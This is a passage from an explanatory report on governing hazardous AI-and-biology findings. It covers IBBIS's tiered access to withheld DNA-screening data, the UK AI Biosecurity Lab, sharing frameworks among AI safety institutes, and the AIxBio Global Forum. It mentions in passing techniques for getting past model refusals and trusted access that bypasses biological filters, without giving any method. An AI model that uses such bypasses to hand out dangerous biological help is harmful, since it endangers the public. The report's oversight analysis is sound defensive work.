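Boateng reads the committee's reasons and replies that she needs the comparison to tell whether a sequence her program misses is a fault she has to fix, because every other program catches it, or a problem for the whole industry, because they all miss it. The committee accepts her argument. She signs an agreement that covers both tiers, promises not to pass anything on and receives the files.

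The rules about identity, purpose, reasons and agreements come from the real scheme, while the committee's judgments are invented. The example also depends on a former employer vouching for Boateng. A self-taught programmer with an equally good product might have no one to do that. Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors whom Microsoft credits with accepting the scheme, raised a related concern at the National Academies workshop, suggesting that scientists with fewer resources could help design access rules.

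The committee has verified Boateng's identity and found that her project makes sense, but it does not know whether one of her two employees has a second employer or whether her office computer is secure.

### A new foundation with a permanent job

IBBIS did not yet exist when Horvitz found the flaw. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, launched it on 15 February 2024 as an independent organisation based in Geneva, according to NTI (2024). Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reports that the launch took place at the Munich Security Conference and that IBBIS planned to work with governments, international bodies and companies.

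According to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science*, IBBIS was created because governments had not provided adequate oversight of fast-moving biology. Its executive director, Piers Millett, co-wrote the 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology.

Little public information is available about IBBIS's funding. Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)*, an entry on a reference site that compiles other sources, reports a launch grant of $3 million from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It dates IBBIS's registration as a foundation to June 2024. If that date is right, IBBIS had been a legal entity for only 16 months when it accepted a duty intended to be permanent.

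The legal form suits such a duty fairly well. A Swiss foundation has no shareholders who could sell it, and its board must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. A public authority supervises the board and can object if it misspends the endowment, but is unlikely to judge whether the committee was right to refuse a virologist access.

The endowment protects the scheme only if it is large enough. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need $1.25 million to cover annual costs of $50,000. If the number of requests doubled and costs rose to $100,000, the same fund would start to shrink unless it earned more or IBBIS raised the difference from other sources. Without the real figures, outsiders can't judge whether the endowment can support the scheme "in perpetuity".

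### How independent the custodian is

No government or company appears to control IBBIS, so it meets the usual definition of an independent body. On its home page, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS*, it describes itself as "the only independent organization" whose primary mission is to reduce emerging biological risks from new technology.

But IBBIS has close ties to this study. Microsoft led the research, supplied the data and paid for the endowment. Alexanian co-wrote the paper and helped design the scheme. IBBIS decides who may see the withheld material, but the authors, including Alexanian, chose what to withhold. IBBIS also develops its own software for checking DNA orders, so someone like Boateng has to ask a competitor for the data, albeit a non-profit one.

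Suppose a scientist asks for the data in order to show that the corrections work less well than the paper claims. A refusal would protect the reputations of Microsoft and of IBBIS's technical lead. IBBIS might have a good reason to refuse, such as a false address on the form, but nobody outside could tell. The scientist could reply to the reasons, but her reply would go back to IBBIS. IBBIS could address much of this by naming its committee, keeping the paper's authors out of decisions about their own data and letting an outsider hear appeals. It may already do some of these things privately.

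An endowment gives Microsoft less leverage over IBBIS than a yearly grant would, because a donor usually cannot threaten to withhold money it has already given. How much freedom IBBIS has still depends on the terms of the gift, which Microsoft has not made public, and on whether IBBIS hopes for another. Even so, the arrangement is better than Microsoft keeping the data itself, because the company's rivals and critics would then have to ask Microsoft for permission to see it.

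IBBIS can also serve people whom a government might exclude. It can apply the same rules to scientists in Accra, Beijing and Boston without requiring security clearances. In 2012, US officials could not find an organisation willing and able to do this for the bird flu papers.

### Vetting without intelligence and promises without police

IBBIS sees only what applicants tell it and what it can check in public sources, so it could miss that a laboratory is a front for a weapons programme when an intelligence agency might know. A patient attacker could get a real university job and write a plausible proposal, and the committee would have no classified intelligence to check it against.

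IBBIS could ask friendly governments about applicants, but that would damage the neutrality that makes it useful. Scientists in some countries would not apply if they thought the American or Swiss authorities would receive their names. Secret warnings would also make it hard for IBBIS to keep its promise to give reasons. If an agency told it to refuse someone but would not explain why, IBBIS could not check the claim or tell the applicant the real reason. It could limit government checks to the third tier and tell applicants about them in advance.

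If an approved user leaks the material, IBBIS can refuse further requests, tell the user's employer and sue for breach of the agreement, but it cannot arrest anyone. A lawsuit in Switzerland might have little effect on a small company in another country, and it would not recover the files. These threats should make an honest scientist careful, but someone planning an attack will not worry about being sued.

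The risk also grows with every copy. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in any year, through theft, carelessness or intent, and that leaks are unrelated. If ten users keep their copies for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 100 users, it is about 63%. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a permanent scheme should limit how long people can keep the data. IBBIS could also let scientists work on the data without taking a copy, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would require for the most hazardous data. That would cost more, and software developers like Boateng would have to run their programs where the data is held.

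It is also unclear how the scheme deals with export law, which complicated restricted sharing of the bird flu papers. If any of the withheld material counts as controlled technology, the American authors may have needed a licence to send it to Geneva, and IBBIS might need another to send files to Accra. People in this field are aware of the problem. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, a one-paragraph abstract, carries a notice that it contains no technical data controlled under either set of US export rules.

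### More data and the next flaw

IBBIS has begun to discuss similar arrangements with others who hold hazardous information about AI and biology. The procedure should be fairly easy to reuse, and Wittmann hopes it will save other teams the year and a half that his own spent on the problem. Funding the arrangements will be harder. A speaker from NTI told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups can't afford to manage access to their work, and that governments should help pay. A university laboratory with an equally dangerous data set probably could not afford an endowment like Microsoft's. If IBBIS accepted the data without one, it might have to spend Microsoft's gift on work the gift was never meant to cover.

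The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which grew out of the manufacturers' consortium, is also preparing for future flaws in screening software. It maintains a shared definition of which DNA sequences are dangerous. Alexanian and colleagues report that its members responded together to the Paraphrase Project and to another study. The members have written data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice and are setting up a permanent working group of toolmakers and the researchers who look for flaws.

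A permanent group makes particular sense here because programs that screen DNA orders tend to share weaknesses. They often rely on the same public databases and the same understanding of biology, so someone who finds a flaw in one program has to warn the developers of all of them. This is much easier if the contact list and confidentiality agreements already exist.

The group will also need a way to deal with a developer that ignores a warning. In cybersecurity, the finder often sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. The threat of publication works because customers will blame the company. In biology, publishing the flaw could help an attacker make a toxin, so a slow developer has less reason to believe the threat. The group could instead tell the developer's customers privately that the product has an unfixed weakness, without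 describing the weakness, so they can buy screening elsewhere.

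## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and international forums

IBBIS controls access to the data from one study. A government that finds a dangerous biological ability in an AI model has no obvious similar institution to hold the finding and pass it to the other countries that need it. In October 2026 the British government announced a body whose name and legal form suggest it might do this, but its first tasks are different.

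### What the lab is for

According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use frontier AI to help Britain understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, including those that AI makes worse. It will start by detecting new threats earlier and speeding up development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

Neither task involves testing AI models for dangerous abilities or deciding who may see the results. The government has not announced that the lab will hold hazardous information for others or release it. Model testing remains the job of UK AISI, which will receive an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

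The lab will probably produce hazardous information of its own. A team that builds software to recognise an engineered virus has to record what the software looks for, and an attacker could use that record to avoid detection. The lab's staff will also have "trusted access" to some companies' models. Such arrangements often let vetted researchers ask questions that a model's ordinary biological filters would block, so the answers could be more dangerous than anything the public would see. The lab will need rules on what to publish even if no other organisation sends it secrets. The Cabinet Office did not describe any when it announced the lab.

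### Who pays and who takes part

The government is putting £165 million into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The lab gets £100 million, and the remaining £65 million is for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. Most of the lab's announced resources come from companies.

| Contributor | What it has offered |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
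| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research; it "will look to provide" trusted access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a London company | Access to its biological AI models, and expertise |

The lab therefore cannot spend the headline £300 million like a cash budget. A model credit pays only for use of the issuing company's own models, so the lab cannot use credits to pay a virologist or spend OpenAI's credits on Anthropic's models. Credits probably also cost the companies less to provide than their face value.

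The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. These agencies could give the lab access to expertise and facilities that a new non-profit would take years to build. The medicines regulator will work with the lab on preparing for health emergencies and on rules for AI-designed medicines.

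### How independent the lab could be

The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move as fast as a leading AI company. It compares the lab to UK AISI, which is part of a government department. A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and charities, but the government has not yet named them or said what they can decide. It also named no director or board when it announced the lab. Until it names them, outsiders cannot tell who could overrule the lab's scientists or dismiss its director.

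The government could close the lab by withdrawing its funding, while the companies could limit the lab's work by withdrawing their support. The government has not said how long the money must last, but if all of it arrived evenly over five years, the lab would have £20 million a year in government cash and £40 million a year in company support, half from OpenAI and half from Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew, the lab would lose a third of its resources but could still pay all its staff. Without the government's cash, it could not pay staff to use the remaining two-thirds.

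The government hopes that philanthropists will also contribute. Their money would make the lab less dependent on the Treasury, but the lab would still depend on each company for access to its best model.

This dependence matters little for vaccine research, which the companies and the lab both want to succeed, but it would matter much more if the lab had to handle evidence against one of its supporters. Suppose a scientist at the lab notices that a supporter's model gives dangerous help that its filters should have blocked. She tells the company privately, which is the sensible first step, but three weeks later the company has not fixed the problem. The lab has to decide whether to tell UK AISI, and perhaps other governments whose citizens use the model. If it does, the company could end the lab's access.

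That would look very bad if it became public, which gives the company a reason to behave well. A contract would protect the lab better. It could bar the company from withdrawing support because of a safety report, and guarantee that the lab may always tell UK AISI about a serious danger. Publishing those terms would not help an attacker, but neither the government nor the companies included them in the October announcement.

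Foreign governments may also see the lab as less independent than its legal form suggests. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes Matt Clifford praising the lab. Clifford leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the British Prime Minister's AI adviser. This is not evidence of anything improper, and few people have experience of both AI companies and government. But a Chinese or French developer would hesitate to report a flaw in its own model to a British lab that receives technical support from an American competitor.

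According to Reid, Britain wants to be an "honest broker" in AI and is creating institutions outside existing government departments to study and use the technology. Moving work out of a department can protect it from ministers but also make it harder to check. Britain's Freedom of Information Act mainly covers public bodies, so it may not apply to an independent non-profit unless the government decides it should.

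### Three tiers for the safety institutes

Governments can already exchange findings about dangerous models through the international network of AI safety institutes. At its first meeting in November 2024, members agreed to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr proposes a way for the British and American institutes, which are closest to the leading companies, to decide what is appropriate to share.

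An official first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or skills in the network. If it would, the official then asks whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or damage national security. If both answers are "no", the institute shares the information by default. If either is "yes", the institute keeps it out of the network for now. If neither is "yes" but at least one is "unclear", officials decide case by case.

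| Tier | Thurnherr's example | Invented biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | A definition of an AI incident | An agreed meaning of "attempted biological misuse" |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods | The tasks in a virology test and the technique for getting past refusals |
| Share only under high trust | Test results for an unreleased model | A finding that next month's model gives dangerous help |

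An institute might still share top-tier material with a particular ally, probably one of the countries that already exchange intelligence. That would leave out most of the places where an outbreak could begin. Export law could also slow an American institute that wanted to send controlled results abroad.

Thurnherr has two main reasons for caution. Companies could stop cooperating with an institute that failed to keep their secrets, particularly in countries where the law doesn't require them to cooperate. A leak could also teach an attacker how testers got a model to show a dangerous ability. Even a forecast without technical detail might persuade someone that a model was worth stealing.

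The proposal covers AI safety in general, but its rule for unreleased models suits biology poorly. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI company from earlier examples, is two weeks from releasing a new model for anyone to download. UK AISI tests the model and finds that it gives detailed help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Because the model is unreleased, the result belongs in the top tier, and officials do not share it with the network. If Larkfield goes ahead, the result moves down to the middle tier on release day, when officials may consider sharing it.

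This order makes sense for commercial secrets, because a competitor gains little from test results for a model it can try for itself, but it makes much less sense for a biological danger. Other countries could use the two weeks to warn laboratory suppliers or press Larkfield to delay, but nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. The finding may also be more useful to an attacker after release, when he can get the model.

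Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that test results on some topics are much more sensitive than on others. In a version for biology, UK AISI could warn the network that a model due for release needs stronger protection without sharing the questions and answers. Larkfield might still object because the warning would reveal that it was about to release a model, so the institute would need to agree the terms before testing began.

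Sharing more is not always better, even among institutes that trust one another, because countries that all use the same tests will miss the same dangers. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should examine some results and methods separately. Institutes could agree on how to conduct a biological test but write their own questions. A single international body that supplied everyone with the same questions would lose that protection unless it paid a second team to challenge the first.

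Thurnherr also expected the framework to need frequent revision because the institutes and their relationships with companies would change, as they have. The American institute has since been renamed and has stopped publishing its safety reports, so other members may get less from it than the framework assumed.

### Turning classified findings into guidance

Countries that aren't trusted allies still need to know what to do about a dangerous model. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggest that AI safety institutes could advise these countries without revealing the secrets behind the advice. They were writing about models that anyone can download, which make the problem international because people can run them in countries with no AI industry or safety institute.

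Under this proposal, governments would pair their institutes with intelligence and biosecurity agencies. Classified information would help the institutes design better tests. The institutes would then act as "trusted intermediaries" and turn the sensitive results into guidance for regulators and for other countries.

In the Larkfield case, British intelligence might know that a group keeps failing at one stage of its laboratory work. UK AISI tests the model and finds that it helps with that stage. UK AISI can't tell an official in Nairobi about the group or show her the test questions. It could advise her to check any model offered by local computing companies for help with failed laboratory work, and to ask for identity checks on users if the model scores above a stated level. She could act on that advice without a security clearance.

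Guidance of this kind gives readers a course of action, whereas a tear line, the shareable part of an intelligence report, mainly gives them less of the evidence. Guidance may last longer, because a rule about how to treat a certain kind of model can remain useful after the original group has disappeared. But it also requires more trust, because the official in Nairobi cannot tell whether the British chose a sensible threshold. If following the advice would make a free model harder to use, local companies may also suspect that Britain is protecting its own industry.

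A second institute in another country could examine the secret evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. The two institutes would have to be independent enough to disagree, which may be difficult if both rely on the same intelligence. A secure enclave could also let the official in Nairobi run the British test on a model herself without seeing the questions. This would at least show her that the British had reported the score honestly.

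Özcan and colleagues give this idea one paragraph and do not specify who would approve the guidance, how quickly it should appear or what would happen if an intelligence agency objected. Not every institute could do the job, either. They describe the British institute as strongly committed to frontier AI safety, Singapore's as more interested in particular applications, and the American one's future as uncertain.

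They also suggest bringing more scientists into the institutes, on the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, and its Scientific Advisory Board regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry could affect the treaty. A similar board at an AI safety institute could tell officials when a test no longer matched what laboratories could do.

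Özcan and colleagues also suggest that the OPCW and a United Nations working group on biological risk could develop common tests, help governments share information and publish guidance on reducing the risk. The OPCW has relevant experience, since its inspectors visit chemical plants under treaty rules that protect companies' confidential information. But it answers to its member governments and has no biological equivalent. The treaty that bans biological weapons has a small support unit and no inspectors, so creating an equivalent body would probably require a new agreement between states.

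### The AIxBio Global Forum

The main forum on AI and biology outside government is the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI, the non-profit that launched IBBIS, set it up in 2024. NTI held the first meeting online that April for more than 25 people, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to help design safeguards, and one said that the benefits of AI would require investment but "the risks will come for free".

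NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the members who agreed to be named, including Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Piers Millett of IBBIS, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Sella Nevo of RAND, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. Others work in India, Jordan, Nigeria and Singapore. Many of these members would struggle to get an American security clearance, so the Forum reaches experts whom a closed government setting would exclude.

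The Forum aims to develop a shared understanding of the risks, spread practical safeguards and promote national and international rules. Small technical groups do the detailed work and bring it to the full membership. Teran reports in *Risky Business* that NTI held one meeting on safeguards for biological design tools and another on tracking and testing new capabilities, with more than 50 experts in all.

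The work NTI has publicised consists mainly of documents for general readers. In 2025, more than 35 experts signed a statement urging governments, companies, scientists and funders to act. In 2026, the Forum published surveys of new technology, and the spring edition reported steady improvement in protein design tools and in AI programs that write code for biologists. Such surveys help officials decide where to look, but they can also create an attention hazard by showing attackers which tools are improving fastest.

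The Forum has also tried to build links with governments. NTI and RAND held a meeting alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 for AI safety institutes, developers and biosecurity specialists. According to NTI (2025), participants wanted technical experts to agree on red lines, meaning AI abilities that would pose an unacceptable biological risk. They also discussed whether the institutes might take part in the Forum.

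A red line would be hard to write for a public audience. "No serious help with biological weapons" is safe to publish but too vague to test. Developers would know exactly which ability to look for if the rule were precise, but an attacker could also learn from it which ability experts fear most. The Forum could publish the general rule and leave the exact test to people with restricted access, but someone would then have to choose those people and keep the test secure. The Forum's three stated aims include neither task.

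### Testers from China and the West

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a working group on biological testing through the Forum. The group's members come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SecureBio provides technical advice.

The group wants to agree on what a test result means before a developer uses it to decide on safeguards, access or release. NTI (2026) distinguishes four things testers may examine. The results below are invented.

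| What testers examine | Possible result | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | It answers 62% of virology questions correctly | That a person could use those answers |
| A complete system, such as a model with search and laboratory software | It completes 7 of 10 planning tasks | How well a different set-up would do |
| The safeguards | They block 97 of 100 harmful requests | That they would stop a new kind of jailbreak |
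| People using the system | They score 20 points higher than people without it | That they would succeed in a real laboratory |

NTI adds that none of these tests measures biological risk directly. The risk also depends on whether anyone wants to cause harm, has the materials and can avoid being caught.

Agreement on these distinctions would prevent some needless disputes. Suppose a tester in Shanghai calls a model safe and a tester in London calls it dangerous. Both could be right if the first tested it with its filters on and the second with them off. They could discover this by comparing descriptions of their methods, without sharing any dangerous questions or answers.

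The group's stated purpose therefore does not require its members to exchange hazardous material. Its existence is good evidence that Chinese and Western testers are willing to discuss methods, but not that they could share a dangerous finding. Sharing one would be much harder, because American participants could face export restrictions and each side might suspect that the other's questions revealed what its intelligence agencies knew.

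Discussing methods could still help in an emergency. If a Chinese developer discovered that its downloadable model gave dangerous help, it would be useful if its testers already knew whom to call in London and had agreed on what counts as serious. They might then be able to send a short warning that both sides would understand. The Chinese and British governments would still have to decide whether they could send anything more.

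### No detailed plan for an independent body

None of these proposals describes in detail a formal body, independent of governments, that would hold dangerous findings about AI and decide which countries could see them. NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) comes closest. It compares ways of organising the AI Bio Global Forum and recommends that in the short term it work like independent international organisations such as IBBIS and the World Economic Forum, which brings governments and companies together. In the long term, the AI Bio Global Forum would strengthen international norms while developing practical tools for more urgent risks.

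This is a plan for a place to meet and develop safeguards. A custodian would need secure storage, staff to vet applicants, and rules for settling disagreements between countries. The rules may be the hardest part. Suppose UK AISI deposits its finding about Larkfield's model, and Brazil, China and the United States all ask to see it. Britain might agree to share it with the United States but not with China. If depositors can choose the recipients, the body would mostly provide a secure channel for sharing that allies could arrange without it. But Britain may not deposit the finding at all if the body makes that choice.

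As a compromise, the depositor could set conditions in advance, such as sharing a warning with every member but the full evidence only with countries where the model is in use. The body would then decide whether an applicant met the conditions. Britain would know what it was agreeing to, and China could appeal against a refusal to someone other than Britain.

NTI also notes in its comparison of existing organisations that a body without official ties to the United Nations or similar institutions may have limited reach. Such ties could bring in more countries and give the body's requests for information more weight, but they could also give governments a way to demand seats on its board and a say in who sees the findings.
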